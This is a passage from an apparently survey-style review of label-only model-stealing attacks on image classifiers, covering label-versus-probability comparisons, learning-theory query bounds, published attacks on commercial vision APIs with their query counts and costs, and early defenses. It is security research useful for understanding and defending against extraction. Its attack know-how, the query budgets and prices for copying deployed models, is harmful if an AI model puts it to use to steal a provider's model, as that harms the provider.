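| CIFAR-10 | 77.29% | 64.20% | about 25,000 |
| Traffic signs | 86.90% | 72.71% | just over 30,000 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.61% | 95.80% | 30,000 to 100,000 |

For the first three tasks, hiding the probabilities raised the number of queries by a factor of about 1.5 to 3. These factors are approximate because fidelity fluctuated by a point or two between budgets. On digits, hiding the probabilities lowered fidelity by only 2.8 points, the smallest loss of the four tasks, but recovering those points took the most queries because the last errors are the hardest to remove. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who always used k-center would have needed nearly 30,000 labels.

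The factor can be much larger. In Shi and colleagues' attack with generated pictures, 200,000 labels gave about 87.9% accuracy, below the 88.8% that 5,000 probability vectors gave. Matching the probability vectors would therefore take more than 40 times as many labels. Once the substitute had learned from the prompts, probabilities apparently corrected its remaining errors much faster than labels did. For small neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues' results imply a factor of at least 20.

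If DFMS's accuracy with labels really levels off within 8 million queries, more queries can't recover the 6.7 points, and the attacker needs better starting images instead. Starting from photographs of 40 classes, the label-only copy reached 92.06%, higher than the 91.24% the attack reached with probabilities when it started from shapes.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would give both attackers the same query images, the same number of queries and the same substitute model with the same starting weights. It would tune each attacker's training separately, with equal effort, because settings that suit probabilities may not suit labels. It would also repeat each attack several times, since many of the differences above come from single runs.

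The loss function is harder to hold fixed. Cross-entropy works with either labels or probabilities, so using it for both attackers would show how much the extra information helps by itself. But an attacker with probabilities can also use a loss that compares logits, which is impossible with labels alone. To measure what a provider gains by hiding the probabilities, a study should let each attacker use the best loss available. A complete test would report both comparisons.

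None of the studies above does all of this. Atli and colleagues come fairly close, because their attack chooses its photographs without looking at the target's answers, so attackers with and without probabilities can send the same ones. On CIFAR-10, hiding the probabilities lowered the result by 17.5 points, but a different training recipe raised the result with probabilities by about as much, from 71.1% to 88.2%. They don't report how the better recipe performs with labels, so the loss under good training could be well above or below 17.5 points. The loss was also larger in their repetition of the *Knockoff Nets* experiment on 256 kinds of object than in the original. In the original, the copy kept 76% to 84% of the target's accuracy with labels and 96% with probabilities. In the repetition, it kept 56% with labels and 92% with probabilities.

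StolenLoRA's random version also allows a fairly clean comparison between probabilities and labels, because the attacker generates the images in advance and can use the same ones for both. Wang and colleagues kept the budget and networks the same, but they don't describe tuning the training separately for labels.

Pal and colleagues gave the attacker with probabilities and the attacker with only labels the same budget, network and number of rounds. The two still ended up with different images, because each chose later images using their current substitute. On clothing images, doubling the rounds from 10 to 20 raised the label-only result from 73.51% to 78.84%, closing more than half of the gap to the 10-round result with probabilities. They did not report a 20-round result with probabilities.

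Beetham and colleagues gave both versions of Dual Students 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, but trained the substitutes with different losses. They used the absolute difference between the substitutes' and the victim's answers for probabilities, and cross-entropy for labels. The choice of loss can affect accuracy substantially. In their label-only runs of DFME, changing only the loss raised accuracy by 12 points, which is nearly as large as the drop in Dual Students' accuracy when it received labels instead of probabilities. However, the loss that helped DFME lowered the accuracy of Dual Students.

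The published pairs also leave out the attackers who may lose least, those with problem-domain data (such as CINIC-10 images for attacking a CIFAR-10 target). The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues lists 11 of its 47 papers as testing both labels and probabilities. Seven of these are data-free attacks, three use proxy data and one uses original data. (InverseNet and DFMS also ran both, although the review lists them as label-only.) *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the success of published attacks mostly reflects the data the attacker already has. If so, an attacker with good data depends less on the target's answers and should lose less when it gets only labels.

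Results from separate papers are only weak evidence on whether this is true. Using original CIFAR-10 images and labels alone, Oliynyk and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-18 substitute to 84.51% accuracy with 1,000 queries and 93.05% with 10,000. DRMI, a 2021 attack by He and colleagues that used probabilities, reached 82.28% and 92.50% at those query counts, on a target of about the same accuracy. But Jagielski and colleagues reached 90.63% with 1,000 probability vectors, using an attack that also learned from unlabeled images. The target in that attack was more accurate, and the three attacks trained their substitutes differently, so these figures can't separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the method.

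## What does learning theory say about the number of label queries needed?

The query counts given so far come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Learning theory studies how many queries the best possible attack needs. That number depends mainly on which classifiers the target could be, given what the attacker already knows. Linear classifiers can be copied with few labels. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of input features and only slowly with the precision wanted. Some deep networks can't be copied efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, but these networks have little in common with a photo classifier.

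### Exact and approximate copies

In a membership query, the learner picks any input and is told its label. A label-only service answers this kind of query. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) traces the idea to work by Angluin in 1988.

The learner starts with a set $H$ of candidate classifiers, called the hypothesis class, which contains the target $f$. In exact learning, the learner must find a classifier that gives the same label as $f$ on every possible input. In approximate learning, the copy $\hat f$ may disagree with $f$ on a small share $\varepsilon$ of natural inputs, and the learner may fail altogether with a small probability $\delta$:

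$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of natural inputs, so the inner probability is 1 minus fidelity. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, an attack must reach 95% fidelity with probability at least 99%.

Wang and Dughmi point out that approximate learning requires some knowledge of the natural inputs, since otherwise those inputs might all lie in regions the learner never queried. Data-free attackers have this problem.

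An attacker who has natural inputs can also test the copy. If the copy disagrees with the target on a share $\varepsilon$ of them, it matches the target on $n$ random ones with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 461$, this is just under 1%. An attacker who sees no disagreement in 461 queries can therefore be 99% confident that fidelity is above 99%.

### Counting the possible answers

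If each answer is one of $k$ labels, $q$ queries can produce at most $k^q$ different sequences of answers. Two candidates that produce the same sequence look identical to the attacker. To tell all the candidates in $H$ apart, the attacker therefore needs

$$q\;\ge\;\frac{\log|H|}{\log k}.$$

This also holds when the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. With a million candidates, the attacker needs at least 20 queries if there are two labels and at least 6 if there are ten.

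The bound for an exact copy of a neural network can be very large. The SimpleNet target described earlier has about 5 million weights of 32 bits each, assuming standard precision. If every setting of the weights gave a different classifier, telling them all apart would take at least 48 million ten-class labels. Oliynyk and colleagues nevertheless copied it to about 92% fidelity with 45,000 labels. Many settings of the weights give the same or nearly the same classifier, and making an approximate copy doesn't require telling those apart.

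The counting bound can also be much too low. Suppose the target labels exactly one of $N$ inputs "positive" and the rest "negative". There are $N$ candidate classifiers, so for a million inputs the bound is again 20 queries. But each "negative" answer rules out only one candidate, so an unlucky attacker needs 999,999 queries. Halving works only when some query splits the remaining candidates fairly evenly, and no query does that here.

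Wang and Dughmi use this example to show that some simple classes require many queries even when the attacker can query any input. Another such class is intervals, which label a number "positive" if it lies between two unknown limits. Learning an interval takes a number of queries that grows like $1/\varepsilon$. However, the special input matters only if the attacker needs extreme precision. If all million inputs are equally common, a copy that always answers "negative" has 99.9999% fidelity without any queries.

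### Linear classifiers and the freedom to choose inputs

Suppose the $N$ inputs lie on a circle in a plane, and the target is a straight line that separates one of them from the rest. An attacker who can query only those inputs faces the same long search as before. The search is much shorter if the attacker can query any point in the plane. Far from the circle, the positive side of the line covers half of all directions, so a few distant queries find a positive point, and binary search then locates the line. For linear classifiers with two features, Wang and Dughmi show that the worst-case number of labels grows like $1/\varepsilon$ when the attacker is limited to natural inputs and like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the attacker can choose any input.

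With $d$ features, free choice brings the cost to about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, whatever the distribution of natural inputs. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, works out when natural inputs are just as good. For boundaries through the origin, two conditions are sufficient:

- No flat surface through the origin contains a positive share of the inputs.
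- Inputs occur in every direction from the origin, or in the opposite direction.

The attacker then needs at most on the order of $d\log^3 d\,\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$ labels. When the ideal query isn't available, the attacker sends a natural input that points in almost the same direction. If either condition fails, some distributions require about $1/\varepsilon$ labels, however many unlabeled inputs the attacker has.

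Photographs fit these conditions poorly. Most directions in the space of CIFAR-10 images look like random noise rather than photographs. Even when inputs cover all directions evenly, the number of unlabeled inputs Sharma's method uses grows exponentially with $d$, which is 3,072 for these images.

### Learning enough to evade a filter

Lowd and Meek designed their 2005 attack, the halving search mentioned earlier, for evasion. Suppose a linear spam filter gives a message a score that is $g$ above the limit. Feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, and changing it costs the spammer $c_i$ per unit. Changing only that feature until the message gets through costs $g\,c_i/|w_i|$. If the costs of changes add up, the cheapest evasion changes the single feature with the largest $|w_i|/c_i$. The spammer therefore needs only the relative sizes of the weights. If the estimates of these are slightly wrong, the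 evasion costs slightly more than necessary.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, give the number of queries for this attack as

$$O\!\left(d\,\log\frac{1}{a\,\varepsilon}\right),\qquad a=\min_i\frac{|w_i|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The attack needs more queries when one feature's weight is very small, because the attacker has to change that feature a lot before the label changes.

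*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the same result, assuming that every weight is either 0 or between $2^{-c}$ and $2^{c}$ in magnitude. Its formula, $O(\log(1/\varepsilon)+\mathrm{size}(c))$, has no factor $d$. The formula probably gives the number of queries per weight, since by the counting bound the total for $d$ independent weights must grow with $d$.

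### Stealing a model as a form of active learning

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' main observation is that every better algorithm for learning from chosen queries is also a better attack. Suppose an algorithm can learn any classifier in $H$ from $q$ queries of its own choosing, with error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. Then an attacker can copy any target in $H$ with the same $q$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ by running the algorithm and sending its queries to the service.

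They tested this on linear classifiers, using only labels. The largest had 64 features and classified handwritten digits. About 900 queries recovered its weights with an error of at most 0.0001, measured as the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors after scaling both to length 1. At Amazon's price at the time, the queries cost 9 cents.

The counting argument shows how good this result is. Weight vectors of length 1 with 64 entries form the surface of a sphere, and those within $\varepsilon$ of any given vector cover a share of roughly $\varepsilon^{63}$. After $q$ two-class labels, the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different guesses. To cover the whole sphere, $2^q$ must be at least about $\varepsilon^{-63}$, which gives

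$$q\;\ge\;63\,\log_2 10{,}000\;\approx\;837 .$$

No attack that works on every such classifier could succeed with far fewer than 900 queries. Lowd and Meek's method used 1,879 queries on the same task and had an error of 0.665, although it was designed for a different goal.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also attacked support vector machines with curved boundaries. Their attacker draws random points, queries the one closest to the substitute's boundary and retrains the substitute. They report 5 to 224 times fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive retraining. The largest saving was on census data, where the attack used 48 queries instead of 10,901 and the substitute was slightly more accurate. On the other three datasets, the attack used 5 to 11 times fewer queries, but the substitutes were 3 to 4 points less accurate, so these figures overstate the saving at equal accuracy.

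Decision trees took more queries. Tramèr and colleagues had copied trees from services that also revealed which branch produced each answer, and they used 18,323 queries on census data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 244,188 with labels alone.

### What "inevitable" means here

*SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, cites this work for the view that model extraction is inevitable because any reasonably accurate model leaks information that enables it. The formal result is narrower, since it assumes that the attacker knows a class containing the target and has an algorithm that can learn that class. It also puts no limit on $q$.

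Without such a limit, the claim is true but of little use to a provider. An attacker could copy any deterministic classifier by querying every possible input, but the number of possible CIFAR-10-sized images has about 7,400 digits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that linear classifiers can be copied from labels with very few queries. They also note that for some classes of models, choosing queries takes almost as many labels as using random examples. They leave the analysis of deep networks to future work, so experiments are still needed to determine whether a given deep network can be copied with a practical number of queries.

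### When some of the labels are wrong

Suppose the service sometimes returns a wrong label. Each answer is wrong with a probability of at most $\varphi$, which is below 1/2, and the errors are independent even when the attacker repeats the same query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that if $q$ queries are enough without errors, then

$$Q=\frac{8}{(1-2\varphi)^2}\;q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries are enough with them, while the failure probability rises from $\delta$ to at most $2\delta$.

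The attacker sends each query $r$ times and keeps the most frequent label. The probability that this label is wrong is at most $e^{-r(1/2-\varphi)^2/2}$. Setting $r=\frac{8}{(1-2\varphi)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$ makes this probability at most $\delta/q$, so the probability that any of the $q$ labels is wrong is at most $\delta$.

With $\varphi=0.1$, $q=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the attacker repeats each query about 144 times, or about 144,000 queries in total. With $\varphi=0.4$, the total is 2.3 million.

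These figures are upper limits, and the attacker can use far fewer queries. For $\varphi=0.1$, a direct calculation of the probability of a wrong majority, instead of the exponential bound, shows that 19 repetitions are enough, or 19,000 queries. Algorithms designed for noisy labels avoid most of the repetition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one by Chen and colleagues to copy the 64-feature classifier when 40% of the labels were wrong, which took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65.

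With more than two classes, the vote can succeed even if most answers are wrong. If a ten-class service is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong class appears about 7% of the time, so the correct class still gets the most votes.

The proof fails if the service always gives the same wrong label for the same input, because all 144 repeated queries then return the same error and the vote can't correct it. A provider who randomizes labels would therefore want an input to get the same label every time it is sent. The theorem also requires $\varphi$ to be below 1/2 for every input the attacker sends. If labels near the decision boundary are wrong half the time, $1-2\varphi$ is zero there and the formula gives no finite number of queries.

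In the theoretical analysis of QEDG, Pei and colleagues present almost the same theorem, with the same formula. They argue that it covers real services, because these make some wrong predictions and may alter their answers as a defense. Altered answers can fit the theorem, but ordinary wrong predictions don't, because a classifier that mistakes a particular picture of a cat for a dog will normally do so every time. Such a mistake also isn't label noise for an attacker who wants high fidelity, since that attacker is trying to copy the classifier's answers, including the wrong ones.

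The theorem also doesn't explain QEDG's low query count. It assumes an algorithm already known to learn the class with $q$ queries, and Pei and colleagues don't derive $q$ for neural networks. QEDG queries each image once and takes no votes.

### Neural networks

For neural networks, computing time can be a bigger obstacle than the number of queries. Pseudorandom functions, from cryptography, are an example. Such a function has a secret key, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish its answers from coin flips, even when the algorithm chooses the inputs. With a 128-bit key, about 140 yes-or-no answers would almost certainly rule out every key but the right one. But finding that key by trying them all would take up to $2^{128}$ attempts.

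No efficient attack can copy a pseudorandom function even approximately, because a useful copy would predict the answers to new inputs better than chance and so distinguish them from coin flips. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) extends this classical argument, due to Valiant, to neural networks. It shows that some ReLU networks with a small, fixed number of layers can compute pseudorandom functions, so no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such networks, even with freely chosen queries.

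The results for shallow networks are more favorable to the attacker. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for learning networks with one hidden layer when natural inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the same task is hard for a learner who gets only random examples, so being able to choose queries helps the attacker.

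For a single ReLU unit with $d$ inputs, *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) proves that even a learner that chooses its inputs freely needs a number of queries proportional to $d$, and that no learner limited to natural inputs can match the paper's query algorithm. However, both positive results assume that the target returns its exact numerical output, so a label-only attacker can't use these algorithms directly.

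*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that recovering a model from answers that compare two inputs is NP-hard. The proof concerns finding a set of at most $B$ queries that distinguishes every pair of candidate models. An attacker does not need the smallest possible set, so this result offers weak protection against theft.

The hardness results rest on different assumptions:

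| Result | Type of access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of depth 6 (2022) | Chosen queries | Decisional Diffie–Hellman: given $g^a$ and $g^b$ in certain groups, it is hard to tell $g^{ab}$ from a random element |
| Networks of some fixed depth (2022) | Chosen queries | Learning with errors: it is hard to solve many linear equations that each contain a small random error |
| One hidden layer (2024) | Random examples | A continuous version of learning with errors, based on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices |
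| Comparisons of two inputs (2026) | Chosen pairs | P ≠ NP |

None of the four results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The four results still stand because they rule out only polynomial-time attacks, and a running time can be less than exponential but still greater than any polynomial. For example, $2^{\sqrt n}$ is less than exponential, but it is $2^{100}$ for $n=10{,}000$. Whether P equals NP remains open, according to The New York Times (2026) in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Only stronger claims, such as that an attack must take fully exponential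 time, would need rechecking if they relied on the hypothesis.

These results show that some networks are hard to copy, but they don't show that networks trained for practical tasks, such as recognizing cats, are. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) have already recovered exact weights from labels for small trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The recovered networks gave the same labels as the originals on over 98% of random inputs.

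### When the service also explains its answers

Some services explain a decision with a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would change the label. A bank might tell a rejected applicant what income and savings would have been enough. Otto and colleagues show that one such answer can reveal an entire linear classifier.

Suppose an applicant has the features (1, 1), and the nearest point on the boundary by straight-line distance is (4, 5). The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the difference between the two points, (3, 4), gives the weights. The boundary passes through (4, 5), so its equation is $3x_1+4x_2=32$.

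The result depends on how the service measures the size of a change. If it adds up the changes to each feature, the cheapest way to the boundary is to raise the second feature alone, from 1 to 7.25. This gives the attacker one point on the boundary but not its direction. Otto and colleagues prove these upper limits for $d$ features:

| What the service returns | Straight-line distance | Sum of changes |
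|---|---|---|
| Nearest point on the boundary | 1 counterfactual | $d+1$ counterfactuals |
| Nearest point with a safety margin | 1 counterfactual and 1 label | $d+1$ counterfactuals and $d+1$ labels |

For 20 features, the attacker therefore needs at most 1 or 21 counterfactuals. The halving attack described earlier takes about 400 labels and gives only an approximation. These limits assume that the service always returns the exact nearest point and accepts any numbers as input.

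A refusal to answer can also reveal the boundary. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies services that may decline to label some inputs. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. If the service declines exactly when an input is close to the boundary, each refusal shows that the boundary is near, and about $v\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries are enough. If it declines at random, the attacker needs about $v/\varepsilon$ queries in the worst case.

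For linear classifiers, labels alone are enough to reach the lower rate when the attacker can choose inputs freely, so the gap doesn't apply. If a service randomly declines 30% of queries, such an attacker only has to repeat the declined ones, which raises the total by about 43%. In Gaikwad's experiments on seven two-class tasks, an attack using labels and counterfactuals needed up to 200 times fewer queries than a published label-only attack.

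### How well the bounds describe real attacks

In theory, choosing queries freely saves the most at a level of fidelity that published attacks rarely reach. Ignoring constants, it reduces the number of queries from $1/\varepsilon$ to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. This is a reduction from 1,000 to about 10 at 99.9% fidelity, but only from 20 to about 4 at 95%, and many copies of image classifiers have lower fidelity than that. This may be one reason active sampling has gained so little in experiments.

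Pretrained models change the problem more. When Raj and Varma's attacker and provider used the same vision transformer and trained only its last layer, the attacker had to learn just a linear classifier on 1,024 known features. With ten classes, that classifier has about 10,000 weights. The general bound for random examples, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite for linear classifiers, grows at least in proportion to the number of weights divided by $\varepsilon$. At the 94.28% fidelity that Raj and Varma reached, the bound would suggest about 180,000 labels, but they used 5,000.

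The bound is so much higher because it must hold for the least favorable arrangement of inputs. Good pretrained features put most cats far from most trucks, so many slightly different boundaries give the same labels on natural images. Raj and Varma's attacker can't have recovered the layer precisely, because the 5,000 labels carried at most 16,600 bits, less than two bits per weight.

In theory, an attacker who chooses the queries needs fewer of them. This reduction is hard to achieve when the attacker can send only images, because a halving search needs inputs with particular features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise the same problem for support vector machines, where a point in the feature space may not correspond to any real input.

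Most of the bounds also assume that some candidate in the attacker's class matches the target perfectly, which may not be true when a ResNet-18 copies a ResNet-34. If the best candidate still disagrees with the target on a share $\nu$ of natural inputs, then by standard results that Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite, the attacker needs at least about $v\,\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case to come within $\varepsilon$ of that candidate, even with active sampling from natural inputs. For $\nu=0.05$, going from $\varepsilon=0.01$ to $\varepsilon=0.001$ raises this from $25v$ to $2{,}500v$.

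The theory best describes a provider's risk when the target is a linear classifier on either tabular data or the features of a public model. If the provider has retrained all the layers of the public model, none of the bounds above gives the number of queries an attacker saves by starting from that same model.

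## Do these attacks work against deployed services?

Researchers have copied classifiers on commercial platforms with a few thousand queries, often for less than ten dollars. But most of the tasks were easy, and most of the services returned scores as well as labels.

Researchers have tested these attacks on two kinds of service. In the first, the provider trains a classifier on images that a customer uploads, and the researchers acted as both customer and attacker. In the second, the provider offers a model built from its own data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives an example of each from Google: customers supplied the training data for its Prediction API, while its Cloud Vision API came already trained on Google's own images. Researchers who upload the training data know exactly what the target was trained on and can measure its accuracy properly.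 They can do neither with a provider-built model, which puts them closer to the position of a real thief.

### What the services return

Most of the deployed services that researchers tested return confidence scores, although papers on label-only attacks often say that real services return only labels. Raj and Varma write that many services return only the top class, and Pei and colleagues write that commercial providers usually do. In 2020, Yu and colleagues listed products from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai, all of which returned confidence scores. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, listed seven products from four of these companies. Six gave scores for several top classes, and one gave a score for the top class only. The clearest example of a label-only service is MetaMind, which Papernot and colleagues attacked in 2016.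 Providers may have changed their outputs since these lists appeared, so the lists may be out of date in 2026.

An attacker can ignore the scores a service returns, as Papernot and colleagues did with Amazon's to test how much labels alone reveal. A real attacker would use the scores, since they usually produce a better copy, so a label-only test on such a service probably understates the risk.

With some products, the score also lets customers set their own threshold for a label. Clarifai's filter for offensive images returned a probability, and Yu and colleagues counted an image as offensive if that probability was above 0.85. A provider that returned only labels would have to set one threshold for all its customers.

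Language models that return a class as text are closer to the label-only case. The most recent tests on commercial systems target such models, including the 2026 attack by Sun and colleagues on the grades given by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wrote the prompts that turned the providers' models into classifiers.

### Models trained on the researchers' own images

Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, which took 36 hours to return a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They then attacked it twice with their method of altering a few seed images. One attack started from 150 digits in the public test set and used about 9,600 queries, and 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled MetaMind's model. The other started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad and used 6,400 queries. That substitute classified only 67.00% of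 test digits correctly, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's model.

They repeated the attack on digit classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for them, each about 92% accurate. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each target misclassified, for two kinds of substitute. The attack in the 2,000-query row used the alternating sign and the limit on new images described earlier.

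| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These rates are high partly because the alterations were large, up to 0.3 of the pixel range. They also count every altered digit the target misread, and the targets already misread about 8% of unaltered ones. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a logistic regression, which is especially easy to fool. Papernot and colleagues don't report fidelity for any of the three services.

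They also tried to make Google's model more robust by adding many adversarial examples to its training data. The attack then fooled it 100% of the time. This was a weak version of the defense, because the platform didn't let them generate fresh examples at each training step, as the technique requires.

In tests on deployed services, later data-free attacks targeted only digit classifiers. *DaST* (2020) attacked an example model on Microsoft Azure that had 91.93% accuracy. The attack's success rate leveled off after 2 million queries when the model returned probabilities and after 20 million, ten times as many, when it returned only labels. With labels alone, 97% to 98% of the adversarial examples made by three standard methods succeeded. *DST* (2022) also attacked an Azure example model, both with labels and with probabilities.

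IDEAL, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, trained a copy of an Azure digit model to over 98% accuracy with only 10,000 queries. That is 6 percentage points above the accuracy of the model DaST attacked. A copy trained only on its target's outputs is unlikely to be that much more accurate than the target, so the two attacks probably targeted different models, and their query counts aren't directly comparable.

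Pei and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they ran several attacks on the same digit classifier, which they trained with Azure Custom Vision. The attacks used only its labels. Their own attack, QEDG, reached about the same accuracy with 20,000 queries as DFTA did with 100,000. They plot the accuracies without printing the values and give no cost. Yu and colleagues list Custom Vision among the products that returned scores, so Pei and colleagues probably chose to use only the labels.

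Yu and colleagues tested harder tasks with CloudLeak, which queries the target with adversarial examples. They probably used the scores the target returned. The table shows their results with the most queries for each model trained on uploaded images.

| Platform | Task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 43 traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.93% | 76.05% |
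| Microsoft | 102 kinds of flower | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.69% | 88.14% |
| Google | 102 kinds of flower | 2,550 | not reported | 89.22% | 88.14% |
| IBM | 83 people's faces | 3,320 | not reported | 84.94% | 83.73% |

Yu and colleagues used the same flower data and the same type of substitute against Microsoft and Google. On Microsoft's platform, adversarial queries produced a copy 9 points more accurate than random images did, as mentioned earlier. On Google's, the difference was 28 points, because the copy made with random images was only 60.10% accurate. The two targets were almost equally accurate, so it is unclear why random images did so much worse on Google's platform.

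Zhao and colleagues had much less success with traffic signs on Azure. Their attacker had the target's training images, but after 4,000 queries the best copy agreed with the target on only 47.21% of test images. The bounds given earlier imply that CloudLeak's copy agreed with its target on at least 54% after about half as many queries. The most likely reason for the difference is that CloudLeak started with a network pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photographs, while Zhao and colleagues pretrained theirs only on the unlabeled traffic signs.

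### Models the providers built

Correia-Silva and colleagues attacked Microsoft's Emotion API, which recognized facial expressions. They sent either pictures of faces or millions of unrelated photographs, and told the service to treat each whole image as a face. Yu and colleagues attacked Face++'s similar service and Clarifai's filter for offensive images, which Zhao and colleagues later attacked too.

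| Service | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft emotions, face pictures | 65,660 | $6.57 | 35.1% | 35.4% accuracy |
| Microsoft emotions, unrelated photographs | 3,420,662 | $342.07 | 35.1% | 34.1% accuracy |
| Face++ emotions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.10% | 70.76% accuracy |
| Clarifai filter, 2020 | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.10% | 91.60% accuracy |
| Clarifai filter, 2023 | 1,800 | $2.16 | not reported | 95.1% fidelity |

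The Microsoft result is the weakest evidence, although Correia-Silva and colleagues describe it as copying at least 97.3% of the service's performance. The service was right on only 35.1% of the test pictures, and guessing among the seven emotions would be right on 14%. By the earlier bounds, the fidelity of the copy made with unrelated photographs could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

Zhao and colleagues' 95.1% is more convincing because it measures agreement directly, on 2,000 images they collected separately. But their task has only two classes and is much easier to copy than classifying 43 kinds of traffic sign.

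It is also unclear how much of this success came from querying the service. To attack the filter, Zhao and colleagues collected 2,500 offensive pictures and 2,500 safe ones, so they already had a rough label for every image. Yu and colleagues did much the same, and the face pictures they used against Face++ came from a public collection sorted by emotion. Comparing the stolen classifier with one trained on those labels alone would show how much the queries added, as with the generated pictures described earlier.

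A relevant pretrained network also helped. Yu and colleagues' best substitute against Face++ was VGGFace, a public network already trained to recognize 2,622 people.

### What a query budget costs in money and time

Correia-Silva and colleagues paid $0.10 per 1,000 queries in 2018. Clarifai charged $1.20 in both the 2020 and 2023 tests, and Microsoft's flower model cost $3.00 in 2020. The seven products that Zhao and colleagues listed in 2023 cost between $0.30 and $1.50. Correia-Silva and colleagues' longer run took just under four days, at about ten queries per second. The table applies these prices and this speed to three query budgets. Its last column assumes a service that allows only one query per second.

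| Queries | At $0.10 per 1,000 | At $1.20 per 1,000 | At $3.00 per 1,000 | Time at 10 per second | Time at 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 | $12 | $30 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 million | $100 | $1,200 | $3,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 20 million | $2,000 | $24,000 | $60,000 | 23 days | 231 days |

These are past prices, so an estimate for 2026 needs the provider's current price and rate limit. Even at ten times these prices, an attack with 10,000 queries would cost no more than $300. The cost becomes significant for DaST's label-only attack, whose 20 million queries would have cost $24,000 at Clarifai's price. That attack copied a digit classifier, which anyone can train from free public data.

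The cheap attacks also cost less than paying people to label images. Zhao and colleagues cite a price of $6 per image from Scale, a data-labeling company. At that rate, labels for the 1,800 images in their attack on Clarifai's filter would have cost $10,800 instead of $2.16. The real saving is probably smaller, since sorting pictures into two classes is simpler than most annotation work.

### What the tests leave open

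The providers don't publish test sets for the models they built, so the researchers had to make their own. Yu and colleagues used about 1,000 images for each model, so the half-point gap between Clarifai's filter and its copy is about five images. The target's measured accuracy also applies only to the images tested. Microsoft's emotion service scored 35.1% on a test set where Correia-Silva and colleagues' own network scored 88.7%, but this is weak evidence of how well the service worked for its customers.

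A provider can also replace its model without notice. If this happens during an attack, the early and late labels come from different classifiers, and the substitute learns a mixture of the two. The risk grows with the length of the attack, so it is small for 2,000 queries and larger for a run of several days. Researchers could detect a change by sending the same few hundred images at the start and end. Correia-Silva and colleagues don't describe such a check.

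Most of the image tests targeted small tasks. Apart from the flowers, faces and traffic signs, the targets had ten classes or fewer, and several only classified digits. The strongest results on hard tasks come from attackers who had related images and probably used scores. No image test shows a data-free attacker copying a provider-built model from labels alone, which would be the hardest case for the attacker.

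The tests also don't show how often such thefts happen, because researchers ran all of them. Papernot and colleagues attacked only models they had created in their own accounts, and informed all three companies. Yu and colleagues reported their findings to five providers, and Face++ encouraged them in reply to test its other services. Public reports would be an unreliable guide to real thefts, because a provider could lose a model without ever finding out. A thief's queries can look like ordinary paid requests, and the finished copy runs on the thief's own computers.

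## Can changing the answers or the model stop label-only stealing?

A provider that returns only labels can still make copying harder by returning some wrong labels or by training a model whose labels are less useful for copying. Changing about 1% of labels barely affects the copy. Defenses that return wrong labels only for unusual inputs have lowered the accuracy of some copies by 60 points, but the attack in those tests used synthetic queries that looked nothing like real images. An attacker who sends natural-looking pictures should receive few of the wrong labels.

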